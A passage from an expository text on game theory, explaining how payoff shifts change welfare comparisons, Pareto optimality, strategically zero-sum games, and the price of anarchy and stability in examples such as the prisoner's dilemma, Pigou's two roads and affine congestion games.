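The only equilibrium is (top, left), with welfare 6, and the best profile has welfare 18. If player 1 can commit to a strategy, the best choice is to play top with probability 1/3. Player 2 responds with right, and the players expect 9⅓ and 6⅓, so commitment raises welfare by 9⅔. If we subtract 8 from player 1's payoff whenever player 2 chooses right, the equilibrium without commitment stays the same, but the gap between its welfare and the best profile's falls from 12 to 4. With commitment, player 1 now does best by committing to top, and both players get 3, as they do without commitment, so commitment no longer raises welfare. A payoff shift preserves the equilibria when players choose simultaneously, but a player who moves first can influence the opponent's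 choice and therefore how much the shift adds to their own payoff.

### Pareto optimality with a large welfare gap

We now change the original prisoner's dilemma by adding 10 to player 1's payoff when player 2 cooperates and subtracting 2 from player 2's payoff when player 1 cooperates.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 12, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 13, 0 | 1, 1 |

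Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and it is now Pareto optimal because each of the other profiles gives one of the players 0 instead of 1. But its welfare is only 2, while (D,C) has welfare 13, a gap of 11. We could make the gap as large as we like by adding more than 10, and mutual defection would still be Pareto optimal.

The two verdicts differ because player 2 would lose 1 from a change that gives player 1 an extra 12. If the payoffs are money and the players can sign a binding contract, player 1 could pay player 2 to cooperate and both would be better off, but the game itself includes no such payment. A reader who knows only that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal therefore cannot tell whether its welfare gap is 0 or 11.

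### Changes that preserve the welfare gap

A constant shift changes welfare by the same amount at every profile, so the welfare ranking and the welfare gap stay the same. If we add 1 to both players' payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma, the totals rise from 4, 3, 3 and 2 to 6, 5, 5 and 4, and the gap at (D,D) is still 2.

A balanced shift leaves the total payoff at every profile unchanged, but it can change whether one profile Pareto dominates another. In the earlier three-player example, such a shift stopped universal cooperation from dominating universal defection. A balanced shift can also make a Pareto optimal equilibrium dominated.

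For example, suppose that each of three players starts with 10 and loses 1 by cooperating. Player 1 also receives 6 for each of the other two who cooperates, and nobody else benefits from cooperation. Everyone defects in equilibrium and gets 10. This is Pareto optimal, because players 2 and 3 fall below 10 if they cooperate, and player 1 cannot get more than 10 unless one of them does. Now introduce two transfers:

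- Player 1 gives player 2 an amount of 3 whenever player 3 cooperates.
- Player 1 gives player 3 an amount of 3 whenever player 2 cooperates.

No player controls a transfer that they pay or receive, so these amounts form a payoff shift.

| | Everyone defects | Players 2 and 3 cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfers | 10, 10, 10 | 22, 9, 9 |
| After the transfers | 10, 10, 10 | 16, 12, 12 |
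| Welfare, before and after | 30 | 40 |

Each player still gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so universal defection is still the only equilibrium, but the second column now Pareto-dominates it. The welfare gap is 10 in both games.

Shifts that are neither constant nor balanced may still preserve a particular comparison. If each player's added amount lies between −δ and δ, the welfare difference between two profiles can change by at most 2δ per player. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has 2 more welfare than mutual defection, so its welfare remains higher for any δ below 0.5. Errors about different players may also cancel. If we overstate the value of cooperation to player 1 by 3 and understate its value to player 2 by 3, the comparison of total welfare between (C,C) and (D,D) is still correct, though the comparison for each player is wrong.

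Rescaling needs more care here than with Pareto optimality. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number multiplies every welfare gap by that number and preserves the ranking of outcomes, but using different numbers for different players can change the ranking. If we triple player 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, welfare is 8 at (C,C) and 9 at (D,C), so mutual cooperation is no longer best. A claim about welfare therefore depends on measuring the players' payoffs in a common unit.

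Leśniak (2013), in *Isomorphic Transition from Cooperative to Defective Versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes further and applies any strictly increasing function to a player's payoffs. This keeps the pure equilibria and the Pareto comparisons between pure profiles, though it can alter mixed equilibria. One of Leśniak's examples is a market with two firms. If each firm's profit is its own output times (12 − total output), both firms produce 4 in equilibrium. Total profit is 36 whether both firms produce 3 and earn 18 each, or one produces 6 and earns all 36. If each firm's payoff is instead its profit raised to a positive power p, the equilibrium is the same for every p, but the outcome with the highest total payoff depends on p. For p = 1/2, the total is about 8.5 when the firms share production equally and 6 when one firm produces everything. For p = 2, the totals are 648 and 1,296.

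### What incentives determine about welfare

Although a shift can give any single profile the highest welfare, it cannot choose all the totals freely. Take two strategies a and b for player 1 and two strategies c and d for player 2. Write W for welfare, and let

K = W(a,c) + W(b,d) − W(a,d) − W(b,c).

Any shift adds the same amount to player 1's payoff at (a,c) and (b,c), and those two totals enter K with opposite signs. The same cancellation occurs for (b,d) and (a,d), and for player 2's amounts. K is therefore the same after every payoff shift. We can also write it as a sum of four pairwise comparisons:

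K = [u_1(a,c) − u_1(b,c)] + [u_1(b,d) − u_1(a,d)]
+ [u_2(a,c) − u_2(a,d)] + [u_2(b,d) − u_2(b,c)].

In the prisoner's dilemma, where a and c are cooperation and b and d are defection, the four terms are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so K is 0. In a coordination game where both players get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, each term is 1, so K is 4.

Half of K is the difference between the average welfare of (a,c) and (b,d) and the average welfare of the other two profiles. In the coordination game, average welfare is therefore 2 higher for matches than for mismatches, whatever the shift. A shift can still make one mismatch the best outcome. For example, using the bonus construction with M = 3 to favour (a,d) gives welfare of 6 at (a,d), 5 at each match and 0 at (b,c). The matches average 5 and the mismatches 3, so the difference is still 2. Because this difference never changes, no shift can make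 both mismatches as good as both matches.

When K is 0, a shift can remove every difference in welfare between profiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare is 2 plus the number of cooperators. If we subtract 1 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates, welfare is 2 at every profile.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

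This is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Subtracting another 1 from each payoff makes it zero-sum. A game can therefore have the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma and still be one of pure conflict, in which every outcome has the same total payoff.

The same test works for larger two-player games. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that a payoff shift can turn a two-player game into a zero-sum game if and only if K is 0 for every choice of two strategies per player. To see why this is enough, fix one reference strategy for each player, t_1 and t_2. If K is always 0, then

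W(s_1, s_2) = W(s_1, t_2) + W(t_1, s_2) − W(t_1, t_2).

The first term on the right depends only on player 1's strategy, so we can subtract it from player 2's payoff. The other two depend at most on player 2's strategy, so we can subtract them from player 1's payoff, which brings the total to zero.

*Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (Lahiri, 2025) studies exactly the games whose welfare splits in this way, and shows that linear programming finds all their equilibria, including the mixed ones. One of its examples resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual non-cooperation gives each player 1/2, mutual cooperation gives each 3/4, and a lone cooperator gets −1/4 while the other player gets 3/2. Total welfare is 1 with no cooperators, 5/4 with one and 3/2 with two, so each act of cooperation adds 1/4. The game has the same incentives as some zero-sum game, yet its equilibrium has a welfare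 gap of 1/2.

Not every prisoner's dilemma has K = 0. In a symmetric one, K is twice the amount by which the gain from defecting against a defector exceeds the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Both gains are 1 in the running example, so K = 0 there. Leonardos and Melolidakis discuss the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Suppose the players can choose only 2 or 3. They get 3 each if both name 3 and 2 each if both name 2. If they differ, the player who names 2 gets 4 and the other gets 0. Naming 2 instead of 3 therefore raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other names 3, and by 2 if the other names 2. This makes K equal to 2, and no shift can make this dilemma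 constant-sum.

With more players, incentives determine less about welfare. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's general test takes two strategies for each of n players and adds up welfare over the resulting 2^n profiles, flipping the sign whenever one player switches. A shift can make the game zero-sum if and only if this sum is 0 for every choice of strategies. For three players, each sum combines eight welfare totals, and the test doesn't constrain any smaller group of them.

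Their example of competing firms shows the difference. Each firm chooses an output, and the market price falls linearly with total output (and may become negative). With two firms, each firm's output lowers what the other earns, and the combined loss depends on both outputs. The amount a shift adds to a firm's payoff cannot depend on that firm's own output, so it cannot cancel this loss. With three firms, the third firm controls neither of the first two outputs, so we can add an amount equal to their combined loss to the third firm's payoff. If we do this for every pair, and also add the negative of each firm's individual revenue and cost to another firm's payoff, the payoffs always sum to zero. The three-firm game then has no inefficient outcome, though every firm has the same incentives as before.

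Contests in which players spend resources to win a prize also pass the test. If exactly one player wins a prize worth v, welfare is v minus everyone's spending, so it is highest when nobody spends anything. Hwang and Rey-Bellet make the game zero-sum by adding to each player's payoff the average spending of the others, minus an equal share of v. Each player's spending, which was wasted in the original game, then becomes a transfer to the other contestants.

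### Strategically zero-sum games

Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced the term "strategically zero-sum" in *Strategically zero-sum games*. As Leonardos and Melolidakis explain, a two-player game is strategically zero-sum if it is equivalent to some zero-sum game in Moulin and Vial's sense, which compares only how players rank their own strategies. The class therefore includes every two-player game that a payoff shift can make zero-sum, and some others. If we double one player's payoffs in matching pennies, the total payoff becomes 1 when that player wins and −1 when that player loses, and K is 4 or −4, depending on the order of the strategies. No payoff shift can make this game zero-sum, but halving that player's payoffs does, without changing any ranking. K = 0 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a 2 by 2 game to be strategically zero-sum.

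Equilibria of strategically zero-sum games can be inefficient. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and its equilibrium has half the welfare of mutual cooperation. Moulin and Vial proved that strategically zero-sum games are exactly the games in which no correlation of the players' choices, within a broad family of schemes, can improve on a completely mixed equilibrium. In a completely mixed equilibrium, every player uses every strategy with positive probability.

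With two players, the amount that a shift adds to expected welfare depends only on how often each player uses each strategy, not on how often particular choices occur together. Correlating the players' choices without changing these frequencies therefore changes welfare by the same amount before and after any shift. In the coordination game, there is an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly and independently, with expected welfare 1. If they instead follow a public coin toss, they always match and welfare is 2. The coin therefore adds 1 to welfare, and does so after any shift. If a shift can make a game constant-sum, this kind of correlation never changes welfare.

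The same reasoning shows when a completely mixed equilibrium can have the highest welfare. Its expected welfare is an average over all the pure profiles, and an average equals the maximum only if every profile has the same total. A shift can therefore make such an equilibrium a welfare maximum exactly when it can make the game constant-sum. Candogan and colleagues show that a harmonic game in which all players have equally many strategies becomes zero-sum when we remove its nonstrategic part, so a shift can make its completely mixed equilibria welfare maxima. These games include some with no pure equilibrium, to which the welfare theorem does not apply.

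The stag hunt fails the test because its K is 8. In its mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, and expected welfare is 6. A public lottery that selects (S,S) with probability 3/4 and (H,H) with probability 1/4 keeps each player's action frequencies the same but gives an expected welfare of 7.5. This advantage of 1.5 remains after every shift, so the mixed equilibrium always has at least 1.5 less welfare than the best pure profile. The gap is exactly 1.5 under the shift that gives both pure equilibria a total of 0, because the mixed equilibrium then has welfare −1.5.

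*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* connects its notion of strategic Pareto optimality to Moulin and Vial's work. It takes each player's payoff at a profile and subtracts what that player would get by switching to their equilibrium strategy while the opponents' strategies stay the same. Any payoff shift cancels. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no profile gives every player a positive result. In the stag hunt, (H,H) gives each player 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 relative to the mixed equilibrium, so the mixed equilibrium is not strategically Pareto optimal. If a two-player game can be shifted to constant-sum, the players' results relative to a completely mixed equilibrium always add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive.

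*Extreme Equilibria* (2026) proves that in almost every game, if at least three players randomise in an equilibrium, some correlated equilibria close to it have higher welfare and others have lower welfare. In exceptional games, correlation may not improve on the equilibrium's welfare. But if the equilibrium is regular, a technical condition that excludes degenerate cases, an arbitrarily small payoff shift is enough to make an improvement possible. Whether such an equilibrium has the highest welfare among correlated equilibria therefore depends on the exact payoff levels, even when everyone's incentives are known.

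## Testing a price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a ratio of two welfare totals, so even a constant shift can change it, although constant shifts preserve the welfare gap and every Pareto comparison. If the shift can also depend on what the opponents do, the price of anarchy can take any value from 1 upwards in any game that has a pure equilibrium and a player with at least two strategies.

### Why the ratio needs a meaningful zero

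*Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum as a measure of how well a system works when self-interested agents share it, and applied it to agents sending traffic over a very simple network. The name "price of anarchy" comes from a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou. Computer scientists already used similar ratios. An approximation ratio measures what an algorithm loses through limited computing power, and a competitive ratio measures what it loses through limited information. The price of anarchy measures what a system loses through a lack of coordination.

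A ratio of delays is easy to interpret because a delay of zero means no waiting. Payoffs often have no such natural zero. Their ratios are then like ratios of Celsius temperatures, where 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) point out that the price of anarchy stays the same if we multiply all payoffs by the same positive number, but not if we add a constant to them.

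The totals must also be positive. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines the measure only for objectives that are never negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if we subtract 1 from every payoff, welfare is 2 at mutual cooperation and 0 at the equilibrium, so the ratio is undefined. If we subtract 1.5, the totals are 1 and −1, and the ratio is −1. If we subtract 3, the totals are −2 and −4, and the ratio is 1/2, as though the equilibrium were better than the optimum.

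### Constant shifts

If we add k to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy becomes

(4 + 2k) / (2 + 2k).

The price of anarchy is 2 in the original game, 22/20 = 1.1 when k is 9, and 2.2/0.2 = 11 when k is −0.9. Some k above −1 gives any chosen price above 1, although the welfare gap is always 2.

For any game with positive welfare at its equilibria, we can write the price as

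1 + (welfare gap at the worst equilibrium) / (welfare at the worst equilibrium).

The price of anarchy exceeds 1 by the gap between the best and equilibrium totals, divided by the equilibrium total. A constant shift changes only this denominator. The effect is the same whoever receives the constant, even someone outside the game. For example, counting a bystander who always gets 18 raises the best total in the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 22 and the equilibrium total from 2 to 20, so the price is again 1.1.

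One of Apt and Schäfer's examples shows how easily such a constant enters a model. In a public goods game, each of n players starts with an amount b and decides how much of it to contribute. An authority multiplies the contributions by c, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divides the result equally among the players. In equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps b. If everyone contributed everything, each would get cb, so the price of anarchy is c.

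Suppose that b is 10 and c is 2, so the price is 2. The result for the same experiment changes with the payments we count. If the experimenter also pays each participant 10 for showing up and we include this fee, the payoffs are 20 in equilibrium and 30 at the optimum, and the price is 1.5. If we count only what players gain on top of their starting amount, they gain 0 in equilibrium and 10 at the optimum, and the price is undefined.

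### Pigou's two roads

The best-known example of a price of anarchy goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between the same two points, and each is too small a part of the traffic to affect it noticeably. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, those on the wide road would need an hour and those on the narrow road 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. No other split has a lower average, so the price of anarchy is 60/45 = 4/3.

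Now suppose that all drivers must first use an access road that takes b hours. This adds the same time to both routes, so the drivers divide between the two roads as before. The price of anarchy is now (1 + b)/(0.75 + b).

| Access delay | Average time in equilibrium | Lowest average time | Price of anarchy | Time lost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 | 15 minutes |
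| 1 hour | 120 minutes | 105 minutes | 1.14 | 15 minutes |
| 9 hours | 600 minutes | 585 minutes | 1.03 | 15 minutes |

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a network like this one to argue that the price of anarchy depends on an arbitrary modelling choice. Traffic policy cannot shorten the access road, but the modeller includes or excludes it by deciding where the trip begins. The paper proposes ratios that do not depend on this choice.

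The choice can also reverse a comparison between two places. Suppose one town has the two roads above and a one-hour access road. Another has no access road, and its two roads take half as long as the first town's for the same traffic. The second town has the higher price of anarchy, 1.33 compared with 1.14, but its drivers lose 7.5 minutes each, half as much as drivers in the first.

The access delay also matters for general bounds. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the maximum price of anarchy is 4/3 for networks of any shape, provided that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and every road's delay is affine, meaning that it is the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to traffic, neither of them negative. *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, lowers this maximum to 4/(3 + η) for networks in which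 every road's delay when empty is at least a share η of its delay in equilibrium. In the two-road example with an access delay, the narrow route takes b hours when empty and 1 + b hours in equilibrium, so η is b/(1 + b) and the maximum is (1 + b)/(0.75 + b), which the example attains.

Correa and colleagues use this result to explain why the price of anarchy is low in realistic traffic models. Traffic engineers often model delays as polynomials of degree 4, for which the price of anarchy can be as high as 2.151, but the highest ratio in a set of computational studies was 1.15. If traffic at most doubles the time a trip takes, as it appeared to in all urban areas in the United States in 2005, then η is at least 1/2 and the bound falls to 1.365. The fixed part of these trips is real travel time, so it is legitimate to count it, but it lowers the ratio by making trips longer and doesn't reduce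 the time that drivers lose.

Subtracting a constant from every trip time raises the price of anarchy. If we count only the part of each trip beyond the first half hour, the average is 30 minutes in equilibrium and 15 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 2. This can exceed the theorem's maximum of 4/3 because the narrow road's delay is now x − 1/2, and the theorem does not allow a negative fixed part.

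### Opponent-dependent shifts

A constant shift in payoffs can bring the price of anarchy close to 1, but it cannot make an inefficient equilibrium optimal. Shifts that depend on opponents' actions can do so, and they can also make the price of anarchy as high as we like while keeping every payoff positive.

Take a finite game with at least two players and at least one pure equilibrium, and suppose that some player j has at least two strategies. For now we count only pure equilibria. We can reach any price from 1 upwards in two steps:

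- The shift from the welfare theorem gives every player 0 at every pure equilibrium and makes total welfare negative everywhere else. Then add a constant K to every payoff, large enough to make them all positive. With n players, welfare is nK at every pure equilibrium and lower elsewhere, so the price is 1.
- Choose a pure equilibrium e and a strategy for player j that differs from j's strategy in e. Whenever j uses this other strategy, add M to the payoff of one other player. Welfare at e is still nK, and no equilibrium has less. But if j alone departs from e, welfare is M higher than before. As M increases from 0, the highest welfare in the game rises continuously from nK without limit, so the price passes through every value from 1 upwards.

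In the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to add x to a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates. With the welfare totals given earlier for this shift, the price is (4 + 2x)/2 = 2 + x for any x of at least −1. Adding 8 raises it from 2 to 10:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **Player 1: D** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike a constant shift, this one also changes the welfare gap, from 2 to 18. The next table compares the kinds of payoff change.

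| Change to the prisoner's dilemma | Highest welfare | Welfare at (D,D) | Welfare gap | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 9 to every payoff | 22 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Subtract 0.9 from every payoff | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 11 |
| Add 8 if the opponent cooperates | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Subtract 1 if the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Move 1 from player 2 to player 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
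| Multiply both players' payoffs by 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Multiply only player 1's payoffs by 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |

Balanced shifts and common rescalings never change the price, though a common rescaling does change the gap.

Small errors in the payoffs can change the price of anarchy a great deal. Suppose each player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma could be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. If each player's error is the same at every profile, the price lies between 5/3 and 3. If the error can depend on what the opponent does, the price lies between 1 and 5. The price is 1 if we overstated the payoffs against a cooperator by 0.5 and understated those against a defector by 0.5, because true welfare is then 3 at every profile. If both errors are reversed, welfare is 5 at mutual cooperation and 1 at the equilibrium, so the price is 5.

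If we count mixed equilibria, the price of anarchy can still be as high as we like, since e remains an equilibrium, but it may be impossible to bring it down to 1. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium always has at least 1.5 less welfare than the best profile. If we apply the shift from the welfare theorem and add 4 to every payoff, both pure equilibria have welfare 8 and the mixed one has 6.5, so the price is 1 for pure equilibria and 1.23 if we include the mixed one.

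A game without a pure equilibrium may have an upper limit on its price of anarchy, however the payoffs are shifted. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads and tails equally often. The original payoffs sum to zero, so welfare after a shift is the sum of the amounts added for the two players. Each amount must exceed 1 to keep every payoff positive, because a player can lose 1 against either choice by the opponent. In equilibrium, each player's amount takes one of two values with equal probability, and the larger of two positive numbers is less than twice their average. The highest welfare is therefore less than twice the expected welfare in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy stays below 2.

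### The 5/2 bound for congestion games

Many results about the price of anarchy concern whole classes of games. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. An affine cost has the form ax + b, where x is the number of players using the resource. By the standard theorem, the price of anarchy in congestion games with affine costs is at most 5/2 if neither a nor b is negative. Unlike the two-road example, these games have finitely many players, so each one noticeably affects congestion. Roughgarden credits the bound to two independent papers, by Awerbuch and colleagues and by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, and shows that it also covers mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

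Some games reach the bound. One has three players and six resources, u₀, u₁, u₂, v₀, v₁ and v₂, and each user of a resource incurs a cost equal to its number of users. Player i can take the short route, u_i and v_i, or the long route, u_{i+1}, v_{i+1} and v_{i+2} (counting in a circle, so that 0 follows 2). If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a resource and each player's cost is 2. If everyone takes the long route, each player uses one resource alone and shares each of the other two with one player, for a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who alone switched to the short route would share one resource with one player and the other with two, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. Everyone taking the long route is therefore an equilibrium. Its total cost is 15, compared with 6 when everyone takes the short route, so the price of anarchy is 15/6 = 5/2.

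Suppose we subtract 1.9 from each player's total cost at every profile. All costs are still positive, because every player's cost was at least 2 in the original game, but the price of anarchy becomes 3.1/0.1 = 31. The theorem still holds, because no affine resource costs with nonnegative coefficients could produce the new table.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, question the assumption that b cannot be negative. The usual justification is that an empty resource cannot have a negative delay. But in a congestion game with finitely many players, each player who uses a resource counts toward its load x, so no player ever experiences the cost at x = 0. Their example is a machine that needs one second for each task and one second to reset between tasks, so x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. This cost is positive and increasing at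 every load that can occur, yet the theorem excludes it because b is −1.

The assumption restricts players' costs. If neither a nor b is negative, doubling the number of users can at most double the cost, since 2ax + b is never more than 2(ax + b). The machine's cost breaks this rule because it triples from 1 to 3 when a second task arrives. A constant shift can also break it. Costs of 2 for one user and 3 for two users satisfy the rule, but subtracting 1.5 from both gives 0.5 and 1.5, which do not.

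Piliouras and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate cost functions from data, and that the best fit often has negative coefficients. Forcing the coefficients to be nonnegative can change the estimated price of anarchy. Suppose two players each choose one of two identical machines, which cost each user 1 when used alone and 3 when shared. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses either machine with probability 1/2 and has an expected cost of 2. The optimum costs each player 1, so the price of anarchy is 2. The best least-squares linear fit with nonnegative coefficients is 1.4x, which gives costs of 1.4 and 2.8. Under this fit, the same equilibrium costs each player 2.1 and the optimum 1.4, so the estimated price of anarchy is only 1.5.

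### Two families of games with unbounded prices

Piliouras and colleagues prove that if costs need only be positive and increasing at loads that can occur, the price of anarchy in affine congestion games has no upper limit, even with two players who have two strategies each. They give two families of examples. The tables below show costs, so lower numbers are better. In the first family, w can be any number above 1:

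| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | w + 1, w + 1 | w, w |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | w + 1, w + 1 |

Both (B,A) and (A,B) are equilibria. Each player pays 1 at (B,A) and w at (A,B), and would pay w + 1 after switching alone from either. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is therefore 2w/2 = w, which can be arbitrarily large. There is also a mixed equilibrium, where each player's expected cost is w + 1/(w + 1), slightly more than w.

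We can build this as a congestion game with one resource for each cell of the table. Each strategy uses the two resources in its row or column. At any profile, the players share the resource of the cell they are in, and each also uses one other resource alone. A resource costs a small amount δ for one user, and the number in its cell minus δ for each of two users, so each player's total cost is exactly the number in the table. If w is 10 and δ is 0.25, the resource for (A,B) costs 0.25 for one user and 9.75 for two, which is 9.5x − 9.25 for x users. All four costs are positive and increasing as long as δ is between 0 and 1/2.

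The second family has only two identical resources. Each player chooses one, paying ε² to use it alone and ε to share it, where ε is between 0 and 1/2:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | ε, ε | ε², ε² |
| **Player 1: B** | ε², ε² | ε, ε |

In the pure equilibria, the players choose different resources and pay 2ε² in total, which is the optimum. In the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities and share half of the time, so they expect to pay ε + ε² in total. The price for pure equilibria is 1, but if we include the mixed one, it is

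(ε + ε²)/(2ε²) = (1 + 1/ε)/2.

The price of anarchy is 5.5 when ε is 0.1 and 50.5 when ε is 0.01. Each resource costs (ε − ε²)x − ε + 2ε² when it has x users. As ε approaches 0, the price of anarchy grows without limit, even though an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost.

The games in the second family differ only in the unit and zero point of their costs. If we divide all costs by ε − ε², sharing costs 1 more than being alone, and being alone costs k = ε/(1 − ε). The price is then 1 + 1/(2k), so it is high only because k is small. The increase in cost per user is tiny only because of the choice of units. The usual assumption that b is nonnegative requires k to be at least 1, which limits the price to 1.5.

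The first family is different, because its incentives change with w. At (B,A), for example, switching alone costs a player w. But for any given w, the high price still depends on the payoff levels. Subtract w − 1 from player 1's cost whenever player 2 plays B, and from player 2's cost whenever player 1 plays A:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | w + 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | 2, w + 1 |

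Every gain or loss from switching is the same as before, but each player's cost is now 1 in both pure equilibria, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1 for any w.

### Averaging over equilibria

The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, even if players are unlikely to reach it. In the three-player game with a price of anarchy of 5/2, each player is indifferent at the bad equilibrium but strictly prefers the short route if there is any chance that another player takes it. Piliouras and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning processes moves away from this equilibrium. Their result depends only on cost differences, so it holds under any payoff shift.

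One response is to replace the worst case with an average that weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which learning reaches it. Piliouras and colleagues calculate this average for replicator dynamics, in which players gradually make more use of strategies that cost less than their current average. In the second family, almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium, so the average price is 1.

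In the first family, the average price is always below 2 if all starting points are equally likely. At least w/(w + 1) of them lead to the good equilibrium, where each player pays 1. Even if all the others led to the bad one, where each player pays w, the average would be 2w/(w + 1), which is less than 2. When w is 2, about 73.64% of starting points lead to the good equilibrium and the rest to the bad one, so the average price is 0.7364 × 1 + 0.2636 × 2 = 1.2636.

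But this average also depends on the zero. Subtract 1 − ε from every cost in the game with w = 2, where ε is now any small positive number. Learning depends only on cost differences, so the same starting points lead to the same equilibria. The good equilibrium now costs each player ε and the bad one 1 + ε, which makes the average price

1 + 0.2636/ε.

The price of anarchy is about 3.6 when ε is 0.1 and 27.4 when ε is 0.01. The shifted game is still a congestion game with positive, increasing affine costs. In every version, the average cost per player is 0.2636 higher at equilibrium than at the optimum.

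Piliouras and colleagues offer two interpretations. If the costs are accurate measurements, no general bound applies and we have to calculate the price of anarchy separately for each system. If the costs are only one of many ways to represent the same incentives, the price of anarchy depends partly on which representation we choose. The right interpretation depends on whether the shifted costs could describe the same situation, and we cannot determine that from the theorems.

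### Checking a reported price

Someone who reads that a system has a price of anarchy of 1.1 or 11 can ask the following questions.

- Where does the zero come from? Time and money spent have a natural zero, but the total still depends on which parts of a trip, which starting amounts and which people the model includes. Payoffs estimated from choices have no natural zero, because choices reveal only differences. It helps to calculate the price with and without each fixed item.
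- Does the model use costs or payoffs? For costs, the price is 1 plus the gap divided by the lowest cost, whereas for payoffs the gap is divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. In Pigou's example without an access road, the price for costs is 4/3. If a trip is worth 2 hours to each driver and we count that value minus the travel time, the payoffs are 1 in equilibrium and 1.25 at the optimum, so the price is 1.25. If the trip is worth only 1.1 hours, they are 0.1 and 0.35, and the price is 3.5.
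- Which shifts could the modeller have made without changing the predicted behaviour? If only constants are in doubt, the welfare gap is reliable and the price is not. If the effects of other players' choices are also in doubt, neither is, and observing more equilibrium play will not help. The modeller then needs separate evidence of how much the players benefit or suffer from what the others do.
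- Which equilibria does the price cover? In the second family above, it is 1 for pure equilibria and 5.5 with the mixed one when ε is 0.1.
- If the number is a general bound, do the measured costs satisfy its assumptions? For the 5/2 bound, a quick test is whether the cost of any resource more than doubles when its number of users doubles. If it does, the bound does not apply.

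## Testing a price of stability

The price of stability measures a game's efficiency at its best equilibrium. In a game with only one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it equals the price of anarchy, so a payoff shift affects both in the same way. In some games with several equilibria, the price of stability never exceeds a fixed limit under any shift that keeps payoffs nonnegative, even though shifts can raise the price of anarchy without limit.

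### Proposing an equilibrium

The worst equilibrium is a natural concern when nobody coordinates the players. Anshelevich and colleagues instead considered a network protocol that proposes a solution to all its users, each of whom either accepts it or defects. The designer of the protocol should then propose the best equilibrium, meaning the best solution from which nobody wants to defect. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), a study of where competing facilities locate, describes the price of stability as the extra cost to clients if the solution has to be an equilibrium but someone can choose which one.

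*On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks* (Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2003) used the measure slightly before it had a name, to study road networks in which each road can carry only a limited amount of traffic. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2003) gives an example that shows why the best equilibrium is of interest in such networks. Drivers can choose between two routes. The first is a narrow road followed by a wide road, and the second is a wide road followed by a narrow road. A wide road always takes an hour. A narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, and it has room for only half of them. A connecting road, which takes no time, leads from the end of the first route's narrow road to the start of the second route's narrow road. There is also a detour that takes M hours.

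If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs 1.5 hours. This is the best possible outcome and also an equilibrium, because both narrow roads are full and nobody can switch to a faster route. Now suppose half the drivers take the connection and use both narrow roads. They need only an hour, but they fill both roads, so the others must take the detour. This is an equilibrium too, and its average time is (1 + M)/2 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore (1 + M)/3, which grows without limit as M increases, while the price of stability is 1. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses prove that with affine delays, the total time in the best equilibrium of any such network is at most 4/3 times the lowest possible, the same bound as for networks without capacities.

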